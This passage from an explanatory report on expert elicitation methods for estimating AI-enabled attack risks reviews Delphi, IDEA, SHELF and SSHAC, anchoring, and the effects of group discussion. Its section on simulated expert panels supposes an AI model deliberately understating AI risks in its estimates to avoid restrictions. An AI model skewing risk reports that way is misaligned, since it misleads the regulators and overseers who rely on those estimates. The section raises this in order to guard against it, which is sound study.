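With 60% confidence, each side of the range becomes a third longer, so 5 to 20 becomes 4 to 24. The method is crude and can produce impossible values. An expert with a lowest value of 2, a best guess of 8 and 50% confidence would get a new lowest value of −1.6, which the organisers would have to raise to zero. The organisers should show experts the converted ranges and let them object.

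The main evidence for the four-step question comes from three studies that Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues published in 2010. In total, 79 specialists in public health and ecology estimated quantities such as rates of infectious disease. After conversion to 80% confidence, their ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, so the specialists were still overconfident, but considerably less so than in most earlier research. In two of the studies, the researchers also compared the method with a three-step version that set the confidence level in advance. The four-step version did better, but the confidence interval for the improvement ran from almost nothing to very large.

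It is less clear whether thinking about the range also improves the best guess. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with 550 people, some of whom gave their best guess before the range and some after it. The experiments didn't settle the question for events that can happen only once. A year later, Hanea and colleagues called the supposed benefit for such events "a sensible but insufficiently tested intuition".

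Hanea and colleagues still recommend always asking for a range, but for one-off events they would use it only to make experts think harder, and enter the best guess alone into the risk model. An expert can be 60% sure that the success rate of repeated attacks is between 5% and 20%, because that rate is a fact about the world, but it is much harder to say what being 60% sure means when the range is for the probability of a single war.

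Organisers can instead ask for percentiles, such as the value that the expert thinks the true figure has a 5% chance of falling below. Many risk models need answers in this form, but people find it hard. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared percentiles with ordinary probabilities in a study of 1,147 people, and some of the percentile answers contradicted each other. Software can catch contradictions, such as a 25th percentile that is higher than the 75th, while the expert is filling in the form.

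Four answers per question also take time. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable, though nobody seems to have measured how quickly the quality of answers declines. An attack with five steps, each estimated without AI and then for models at five benchmark levels, requires 30 questions. A panel with one day would have to drop some levels or combine some steps.

### Weakening the anchors

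The easiest countermeasure, warning experts about anchoring, doesn't work very well. In experiments that Timothy Wilson and colleagues published in 1996, people still showed the effect after being warned about it, and offering a prize for accuracy didn't eliminate it either. Like the estate agents, people may not notice when a number has influenced them, so they don't know what to correct.

Having people argue against the number helps more. In a German study from 2000, researchers mentioned either a high or a low price for a used car, then asked car experts to value it. The price had a much weaker effect on experts who first had to give reasons why it might be wrong. In a risk workshop, the organisers could ask for two reasons why the true success rate might be well above the stated baseline and two why it might be well below. Asking for reasons in only one direction could introduce a new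 bias.

Organisers can also ask each expert for a baseline estimate before showing the data, then allow revisions. Each expert's first number may still act as an anchor, but the panel won't all have the same one. If the private estimates average 15% and the organisers had planned to announce 5%, they should discuss the difference before going on. The case for this step rests on general research about anchoring. Organisers could easily test it by giving half of a large panel the baseline at the start.

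Varying the task order works similarly. Half the experts can start with the easiest benchmark task and the other half with the hardest. Each expert may still be anchored, but the errors will partly cancel in the average, and comparing the halves gives a rough measure of the effect. If the first half gives an average success rate of 6% for a task and the second half gives 12%, the organisers should report that the order may have doubled the estimate. With only five people in each half, though, a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

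There is better evidence that training reduces overconfidence than that it reduces anchoring. In a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies, participants were overconfident by only about three percentage points on average, and training and teamwork together reduced this to one. Those forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they were right. A risk panel usually meets for a few days and may wait years for an outcome, so an hour of practice on questions with known answers is unlikely to help as much.

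## Running the rounds of estimation

Once the questions are ready, the organisers must decide how many times each expert answers and what contact the experts have between rounds. An expert who hears colleagues' reasons may correct a mistake or give in to whoever sounds most confident. Four established protocols handle this trade-off differently.

To compare them, suppose five experts estimate how often attacks on hospitals succeed when the attackers have a certain AI model. Before communicating with each other, they answer 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 40%.

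### Four protocols

In a classic *Delphi*, the experts never meet or learn who gave which answer. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes four rounds of questionnaires. In the first, everyone gives an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4. In the second, they see the group's median (here 8%) and the range of the middle half of the answers (6% to 10%). They can revise their estimates and have to give reasons. In the third, they read a summary of the reasons for high and low answers and criticise any they find unconvincing. In the fourth, they read the criticisms and give a final estimate, and the median of these is the panel's answer. In the version described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), the organisers invite anyone outside the middle half to defend or reconsider their answer, so the expert who said 40% would have to explain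 it in writing.

Some organisers keep running rounds until the panel reaches a consensus, but definitions of consensus range from 51% to 80% agreement, according to *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024). The European Food Safety Authority's protocol avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance and then combining the answers with a formula.

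The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. The experts research the question and privately give their estimates, often using the four-step question. They then compare their answers and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Finally, each gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. In the example, the expert who said 40% might mention that she assumed the attackers already had an administrator's password. If she then lowers her estimate to 12% and nobody else changes theirs, the average falls from 13.6% to 8%. In a Delphi, the others would learn of the misunderstanding only if she happened to write down her assumption. Hemming and Burgman point out in *Who to Trust?* that organisers can run IDEA by email, which suits a modest budget.

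Experts using the *Sheffield elicitation framework* (SHELF) have to produce a joint probability distribution. Each expert first works one out separately with a facilitator. The experts then meet, usually in person, and try to agree on a single distribution. If they can't, they consider how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. Such an observer might centre the distribution on 8% but leave some probability around 40%. Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution too narrow, and that preventing this takes an experienced facilitator.

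The fourth protocol comes from earthquake engineering. In the 1980s, two large studies of the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern USA got very different results for many of the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, investigated why. In its 1997 report, the committee attributed the differences more to the studies' procedures than to the seismology, and set out a new procedure with four levels of effort.

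At the third level, a small integration team holds at least three workshops. Specialists present the available data at the first and defend rival models against each other at the second. At the third, they criticise the team's draft. A separate panel of reviewers follows the whole process. The specialists don't vote, and the team doesn't average their opinions. Instead, it builds a distribution that should cover every technically defensible view, and it takes responsibility for the result. If the 40% estimate rested on good evidence, the team could give it more weight than one vote in five, and if it rested on a misreading, the team could drop it. (At the fourth level, several evaluators each build a model of their own and a facilitator combines them.)

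| | Panel size | Time | Main costs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Delphi | From a handful to hundreds | Three to four months for three rounds | Experts' time, and staff to summarise comments | Median and spread of the final answers |
| IDEA | 4 to 10 per group | A day or two in person, or several weeks by email | Experts' time and a facilitator | Combined private estimates |
| SHELF | 4 to 10 | A day or two, plus preparation | Travel and an experienced facilitator | One agreed distribution |
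| SSHAC, third level | A small team, with dozens of specialists and reviewers | Usually several years | Often millions of dollars | The team's distribution of defensible views |

The panel sizes for IDEA and SHELF follow the advice of Hanea and colleagues, who also suggest recruiting a few spare experts in case some drop out. They knew of no well-powered experiment comparing IDEA, SHELF and other established protocols. Three years later, Soares and colleagues still found little or no evidence for choosing one approach over another.

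The choice therefore has to depend on practical considerations. IDEA looks like the best default for an AI workshop, because experts easily misread an unfamiliar scenario and can correct this in discussion, and the second private estimate lets them keep disagreeing. A Delphi makes more sense if the panel is large or if its members can't speak freely in front of each other, as might happen with employees of competing AI companies. A full SSHAC study would be hard to justify for most AI scenarios, since developers would probably replace the model several times before the team finished. But a regulator could still follow SSHAC in naming a team that has to defend the final distribution.

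### The first Delphi experiment

The RAND Corporation developed Delphi to answer a question that nobody could test. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to take the position of a Soviet planner, choose the best American industrial targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a set amount. The panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The work stayed secret for about ten years before Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the method in *Management Science*.

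The experts answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals. After the first, the researchers interviewed each expert about how he had reached his number and how it broke down by industry. They held further interviews after the third to clear up ambiguities.

The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1. The last ranged from 167 to 360, or about 2 to 1 (Brown gives about 3 to 1). But Brown also reports that the experts' lists of targets were quite different, and that the steel industry was the only target they all chose. Experts who chose different targets had little reason to arrive at the same number of bombs, so some of the agreement may have come from seeing each other's figures. Nobody ever found out how many bombs it would have taken, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the final range was closer to the truth than the first.

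### Convergence is not accuracy

The five hospital estimates might narrow to between 7% and 9% after three rounds, and that range would look equally convincing whether or not it was right. The panel would have done very well if the true success rate were 8%, but if it were 20%, the experts would have moved from a range that contained the true rate to one that didn't.

In 1964, RAND tested the effect of feedback using 20 almanac-type questions to which the researchers knew the answers. Some of its staff answered four questionnaires and saw feedback about the group's answers after each of the first three. A control group answered twice without feedback. The feedback group reached a sharper consensus, but Brown reports that its medians were no more accurate than the control group's second answers. The control group's answers also converged, so some of the movement in a Delphi may come from people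 thinking again rather than from feedback.

Larger experiments in 1968 produced more favorable results for Delphi. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes ten of them, in which 14 groups of students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimates more accurate and face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. How much people changed their answers depended on how far those answers were from both the group's median and the truth. A plausible explanation is that people who knew the answer were less willing to abandon it.

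Dalkey also found that a group's average error on the first round rose in step with the spread of its answers. The first-round spread is therefore a useful warning of how wrong a panel might be, but feedback narrows that spread. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that most of the narrowing happens between the first and second rounds. Organisers should publish the first-round answers alongside the final ones so that readers can see the original spread.

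Forecasts resemble risk estimates more than almanac facts do. In an experiment by Robert Campbell, graduate students in two business seminars predicted 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966. Half used Delphi, and the other half used ordinary forecasting methods and could talk to each other freely. The Delphi groups were more accurate.

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted the results of such experiments. In 12 studies, Delphi did better than combining individual estimates from people who had no contact with each other; it did worse in two and tied in two. It did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

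This is reasonably good evidence that a Delphi is better than a committee meeting, but a count of wins doesn't show how large the gains were. Rowe and Wright also caution that laboratory Delphis differ in important ways from the original method. Many experimenters used students instead of specialists and sent back only numbers, without the reasons that members of a real panel give each other. RAND itself had published a much harsher verdict in 1974, when Sackman concluded in *Delphi Assessment* that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had shown it to be scientifically sound.

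In the main test of IDEA, published in 2018 by Victoria Hemming and four colleagues, 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef estimated 14 future physical and biological quantities there. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to eight groups, which worked remotely, and scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. A group's combined estimate was almost always better than its members' individual estimates, and the discussion and second round improved both.

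The trial is encouraging because the participants had to predict things that hadn't happened yet. But all eight groups used the protocol, so the trial can't separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of answering twice, as RAND's control group did in 1964. Reef scientists also have years of monitoring data, while experts on AI-assisted attacks have much less evidence to share. The trial can't show whether sharing weak evidence helps as much as sharing good evidence.

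A large panel could test the effect of feedback by having a third of its members answer twice without it. On questions with known answers, the organisers could then check whether feedback made the other experts' estimates more accurate or only more alike.

### A Delphi on 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent Delphi on AI risk, run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three online rounds in September, October and November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they considered within their expertise, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

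For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for five of the risks:

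| | Business as usual | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10% and all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

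These figures are less apocalyptic than they sound, because "catastrophic" covered a very wide range of outcomes. It could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or something harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is low for a catastrophe, since $100 billion is less than 0.1% of what the world economy produces in a year. A type of fraud that costs slightly more than $20 billion a year could reach it if an expert added up losses over the five years. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a pilot test showed that some risks already did more damage than that. The change left the scale with no level for a loss of $50 billion.

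The definition of catastrophe probably explains much of the difference from the forecasting tournaments described earlier, in which a catastrophe meant hundreds of millions of deaths. Saeri and colleagues put those tournaments' estimates for 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The same person could reasonably estimate a 20% chance of a $100 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of 800 million deaths.

Readers also shouldn't combine the probabilities, because the risks aren't independent and some overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". A calculation that assumed independence would turn 18 risks, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, into an 85% chance of at least one. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe and warn against inferring it.

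The panel may have been more worried than the field as a whole. Some experts nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited, directly or through colleagues, completed the survey. Letting people rate only their own specialities may have raised the estimates further. Dropout was less of a problem. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, whereas about half the experts in the 2022 extinction tournament dropped out.

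Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments. It's hard to judge what the rounds achieved, because Saeri and colleagues have made their data public but their paper gives no figures for how far the estimates moved. The paper illustrates feedback on the severity questions only for the third round, so the experts may have had just one chance to revise those answers in response to the group. The survey form filled in each person's previous answers, which saved time but may have anchored people to them.

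The study's main limitation for a risk model is that the experts estimated hazards, such as "dangerous capabilities", rather than specific scenarios. The experts may also have differed in what they pictured as "pragmatic measures", because the researchers kept the description of these measures short to avoid anchoring them. The estimates can help a regulator decide which hazards deserve a workshop but can't replace the workshop.

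### Panels of simulated experts

AI had a small part in that study, summarising the experts' comments for each other to read. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the experts with a language model given several personas, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each persona estimates a quantity and writes down its reasons. Another instance of the model summarises the answers, and the personas estimate again.

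Simulated panels are attractive because they are fast. A human Delphi takes months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The NRC's 1990 follow-up to the Reactor Safety Study used several hundred experts over several years. Organisers can rerun a simulated panel whenever the evidence changes, and they can choose whether to give its members their earlier answers.

To check the panel's accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results. They hid one AI agent's score, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked the panel to estimate the missing one. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12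 to 20 points.

These results are impressive, but the task was narrower than estimating risk. The panel could place an unknown score among the known scores of similar agents, but nobody has a list of true success rates for attacks on hospitals. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40, so the panel relied heavily on knowing which agents were stronger. The personas' stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The test also used a single round, so it did not measure whether the Delphi process helped.

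Lorenz and Fritz compared simulated panels with human ones on quantities that nobody can check. The human estimates came from a study published in March 2025, in which Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and four colleagues asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker was to develop malware with the help of AI models of increasing ability. The two panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by only 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. But if the second panel was right, GPT-5.1's estimates were badly wrong, because they were so close to the first panel's.

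Simulated panels did less well at estimating open-ended numbers, such as how many criminals would launch attacks, and at forecasting far ahead. In a repeat of a study on melting ice sheets, they put the median contribution to sea level rise by 2050 under high warming at about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm.

In a ransomware study, one disagreement between simulated panels and human experts came from the organisers' wording of a question. The form included the figures that 30% of victims paid and that those who did paid $550,000, followed by a question about the size of the ransom. Four of the five personas in each panel included victims who paid nothing in the average, so they started from $165,000 (30% of $550,000). After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. This suggests that simulated panels could be an inexpensive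 way to find ambiguous questions before real experts see them. The result is weaker evidence that the panels are accurate, because the researchers looked for the mistake after the answers had differed from the human ones.

A simulated panel also produces less disagreement than its list of members suggests. In the ransomware study, personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and only 0.5 after feedback. The same persona running on different models differed by 4.8 points, and feedback barely reduced this. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, averaging them removes only about 2% of the typical error. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models to judge uncertainty, because the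 final spread is too narrow.

The most serious objection to using simulated panels for AI risk is that the AI would be judging its own danger. A developer could train its model, deliberately or not, to play down the risks of AI. A model that underestimates what it can do would repeat that error in its panel estimates, and a model that preferred to avoid restrictions would have a reason to give low ones. Lorenz and Fritz didn't test for any of these problems. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates of the malware risk than the first human panel, whereas a self-serving model would give lower ones, but one comparison can't rule out the problem.

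Organisers can reduce the danger by using models from several developers and excluding those made by the company whose product they are assessing. They can also include questions whose known answers are embarrassing for AI companies, to check whether a model's estimates are skewed in those companies' favour. For now, simulated panels are best suited to testing questions and finding out which estimates depend on which evidence. Human experts should produce any number that a regulator intends to use as grounds for restricting a model.

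## What group discussion does to the estimates

The two human panels whose malware estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points were halves of the same workshop, working from the same scenario and evidence during the same two hours. SaferAI published every expert's estimates from before and after each discussion, so readers can see how discussion changed them.

### Two groups in one workshop

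Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts about one step of a larger attack, in which a criminal group has already tricked its way into a large American company and now has to create and deploy malware. The organisers told the experts that professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, the experts then estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from a language model that could solve that task but none harder.

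Each task took 15 minutes. The experts spent half of that reading a description and making a first estimate. They then had five minutes to look at their group's answers and discuss them with a moderator, and two and a half minutes to revise.

The sample was tiny. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted, two of them couldn't attend, and two more left after the first hour. That left four experts in Group A and three in Group B. The organisers later excluded responses from two experts who had misread the question, and the published data for the last three tasks cover only three people in Group A and two in Group B. These are the groups' average estimates:

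| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were tidy, isolated puzzles, unlike the messy work of developing real malware, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model.

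Murray and colleagues attribute the split to each group converging on its own rationale during discussion. The raw estimates only partly support this. The groups had discussed only one task, and finished it about one point apart, before giving first answers 16 points apart on the 42-minute task. On the hardest task, discussion widened the gap by only about one point. Earlier discussions may still have shaped first answers on later tasks. Before revising an estimate for the last task, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had suggested paying more attention to whether an exercise resembled a real network and less to how hard it was. But Group A's members may simply have been more impressed by the benchmark from the start, and seven experts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

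Most individual changes were small. Of the 29 pairs of estimates, 10 didn't change, 12 changed by less than five points, and 7 changed by five or more. The largest change was on the easiest task, where one member of Group B went from 75% to 30% after seeing that the other two had answered about 25%. The discussion probably caught a misunderstanding. In Group A, an expert went from 40% to 55% on the four-hour task after colleagues had said 55% and 60%. That change is harder to interpret, because the expert may have heard a good argument or may have given in, and the estimates would be the same either way.

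Some participants felt their estimates drift upward as the tasks got harder, but one expert went down from 45% to 40% between the second and third tasks, judging the third more tedious than creative. The order of the tasks may still explain some of Group A's rise from 28% to 72%.

For the hardest task, the five final answers average 58%, but none is between 38% and 70%. A regulator would learn more from the two groups of answers shown separately, along with the reason they disagree. Researchers could investigate whether hacking exercises are a good guide to malware development, and Murray and colleagues recommend trials that directly measure how much a model helps.

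### When individuals improve and the average gets worse

Averaging cancels only the errors that experts don't share, and discussion can make them share more. For any group of estimates:

**(error of the average)² = average of (individual error)² − average of (distance from the average)²**

Discussion can make every expert more accurate while making the panel's average less accurate. Suppose the true success rate is 10% and two experts estimate 4% and 16%. Each is off by six percentage points, but their average is exactly right. They then talk, and the more confident expert persuades the other to agree on 13%. Each is now off by only three points, but so is their average. The squared error of the average equals the experts' mean squared error minus the variance of their estimates, so it rises from 0 (36 − 36) to 9 (9 − 0).

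Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing other people's answers affects estimates among 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Between rounds they saw no answers, the group's average, or everyone's answers. They earned money for accuracy, so they gained nothing by conforming. Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of estimates without significantly reducing the group's error. The truth tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, yet the students became more confident.

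The experiment may have made influence look worse than it is, because students saw the arithmetic mean, which a few huge guesses can distort. Switzerland's population density is 184 people per square kilometre. The median first answer was 130, but the mean was 2,644. A student who moved towards a mean like that would usually have moved away from the truth. Organisers can avoid this problem by sending back the median.

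*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) reports a more encouraging result from letting people explain their answers. Students answered 16 questions, saw the first answers and confidence ratings of their group of eight to ten, and had 90 seconds to type comments to each other before answering again privately. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who answered twice on their own didn't improve on any. In one version, the median error for the height of the world's tallest building fell from 2,093 feet to 948 feet.

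The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons that favoured discussion measured individuals' errors, while Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's error. Individuals' errors can fall while the group's error rises, as with the two experts who settled on 13%. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that sharing numbers without reasons also improved accuracy, by a similar amount whether people saw all the estimates or only their average. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on how concentrated influence is in a few people, in combination with how the first estimates are distributed. A panel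 with one dominant member can therefore get a very different result from a panel of equals, even if both follow the same procedure.

### What experts don't mention, and whom they believe

Sharing evidence is the main reason to hold a discussion, but groups are bad at it. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students had to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the strongest candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, so each student knew only a few. These groups had the same facts between them, but only 18% chose the strongest candidate. Their members began with a preference for someone else and mostly talked about what they all already knew.

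An expert panel can easily be in the same position. If only one member knows that hospitals often can't restore their backups, nobody else will think to ask about it, and she may not realise that the others don't know.

Status can also matter more than knowledge. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Torrance gave short puzzles to American bomber crews. When the pilot knew the right answer, 94% of crews adopted it. When the gunner knew it, only 63% did, even though a pilot's training doesn't help with an arithmetic puzzle. Unlike the gunner, a junior analyst with a good estimate of next year's ransomware attacks can't prove that it is right.

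Discussion among people who already lean the same way tends to push them further. In 2005, researchers had 63 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss three political issues, including a climate treaty, with people from their own city. The liberals became more liberal, the conservatives became more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike. The effect on an expert panel may be smaller, because the study measured political attitudes rather than estimates of facts. But a panel recruited mainly from people who are worried about AI, or mainly from people who aren't, would also consist of people who already lean the same way.

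### Testing a structured technique

Intelligence agencies have tried to prevent errors of judgement by giving analysts fixed procedures. One of the best known is the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH). The analyst draws a grid with hypotheses along the top and evidence down the side, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. The analyst then ranks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely, without counting the evidence in favour of any hypothesis.

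Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use this method (ACH), after half a day's training, or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it, which was enough information to calculate the right answer. With ACH, 36% of analysts chose the right tribe, and 33% did without it. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

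ACH also had some bad effects. Nine of the 25 analysts who used it reached a conclusion that didn't match their own grid. In the cases the researchers could check, nobody in the other group contradicted their earlier working. Only three ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the other 25 analysts, probably because ACH has no step for doing so.

The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Adjusting each analyst's answers to total 100% cut the average error by about a third. A risk workshop can make the same adjustment to the probabilities for any set of outcomes, exactly one of which must occur.

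The experiment is a limited test of ACH. Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so Dhami and colleagues tested the technique as analysts use it rather than as its inventor intended. The analysts also worked alone, so the experiment did not test supporters' claim that a shared grid helps a group find where it disagrees. That claim may be true, but there is little evidence for it.

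### Team B

Another way to challenge a group's view is to set up a rival group. In 1975 a board of outside advisers to President Ford thought, with some reason, that the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet strategic weapons. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* recounts that a 1966 estimate had predicted 800 to 1,200 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1976, and the actual number was 1,601. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted the board's proposal for a competing assessment, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Three panels of outsiders, together known as Team B, received the same data as the government's analysts. Two panels dealt with technical questions and one with Soviet objectives.

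The Senate's intelligence committee reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). It accepted that outside experts should be able to challenge official estimates, and it thought the technical panels had worked well, with a real exchange of views. But the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one part of the range of opinion, so its outcome was in effect decided in advance. The agencies made this worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate outsiders. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the official estimate gloomier.

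Team B's forecasts were poor. *It's Time to Bench Team B*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, reports that Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Soviets deployed only 235. It also reports that a 1989 CIA review found the agency's own assessments had substantially overestimated the threat every year from 1974 to 1986. If so, Team B wanted to raise official estimates that were already too high.

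Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of Team B's report, argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes Team B identified, such as looking at each enemy weapons programme in isolation. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't make Team B's forecasts any better. An AI company that disliked its panel's estimate could likewise commission a second opinion from well-known optimists.

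### Why forecasting teams did better

The best evidence in favour of discussion comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analyses forecasts by 743 of its participants on 199 events. The teams did about 10% better than the individuals, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*.

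Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, attribute the benefit to team members being able to share information and discuss the reasons for their forecasts. Members didn't have to agree, because each still submitted their own forecast. Rank mattered little, since most were volunteers who knew each other only online. Perhaps most importantly, many questions resolved within months, so a team could find out whose arguments had been right. A panel estimating the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic can copy the other conditions but can't get such quick feedback.

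It isn't certain that working in teams made people better forecasters. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyses the data with a statistical model of each participant's underlying ability and disputes the original interpretation, arguing that the researchers hadn't controlled for differences in method. For example, if team members updated their forecasts more often, some of their advantage could have come from forecasting closer to the event, when the outcome was easier to predict. Teams wouldn't have that advantage in a workshop where everyone answers the same questions on the same day.

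### The ice that the IPCC left out

A group that can't agree on an estimate may leave it out. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, a range that excluded any future rapid acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. The report disclosed this and added that the upper end would be 10 to 20 cm higher if the flow increased in line with warming. The IPCC gave no upper limit because it thought it understood the process too poorly. A casual reader could still have concluded that the worst case had become less bad, since the 2001 report had given a range of 9 to 88 cm by 2100.

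Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer interviewed scientists and studied IPCC documents to find out how this had happened. In 2001 the IPCC had been fairly confident that the West Antarctic ice sheet would add little to sea level this century. A year later, Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Existing models couldn't reproduce such rapid changes, so the scientists writing the next report no longer trusted them but had no replacement.

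O'Reilly and her colleagues argue that the explanation is partly the new science and partly how the IPCC selected its authors and how those authors worked together in their writing groups. The 2007 report covered ice observations, sea level observations, and projections in separate chapters, so the people who knew most about ice sheets weren't necessarily those who wrote the projections.

With Keynyn Brysse, the same three researchers later claimed more broadly that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and worry about being called alarmist, so their assessments tend to understate change. The sea-level range fits this well, but other cases don't. In another volume of the 2007 assessment, the IPCC said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. That date was far too early, and the IPCC admitted the mistake in 2010. The direction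 of the bias probably depends on which mistake a group's members would find more embarrassing. AI safety researchers may well find it more embarrassing to miss a danger than to exaggerate one.

Later IPCC reports included faster ice flow in their sea-level estimates. The 2013 report gave a likely rise of 52 to 98 cm by 2100 for the highest emissions, and warned that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. The 2021 report gave a likely range of 63 to 101 cm for very high emissions. It also said that a rise of nearly 2 metres couldn't be ruled out, based partly on a formal elicitation of ice-sheet experts.

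### Eight weeks of argument about AI

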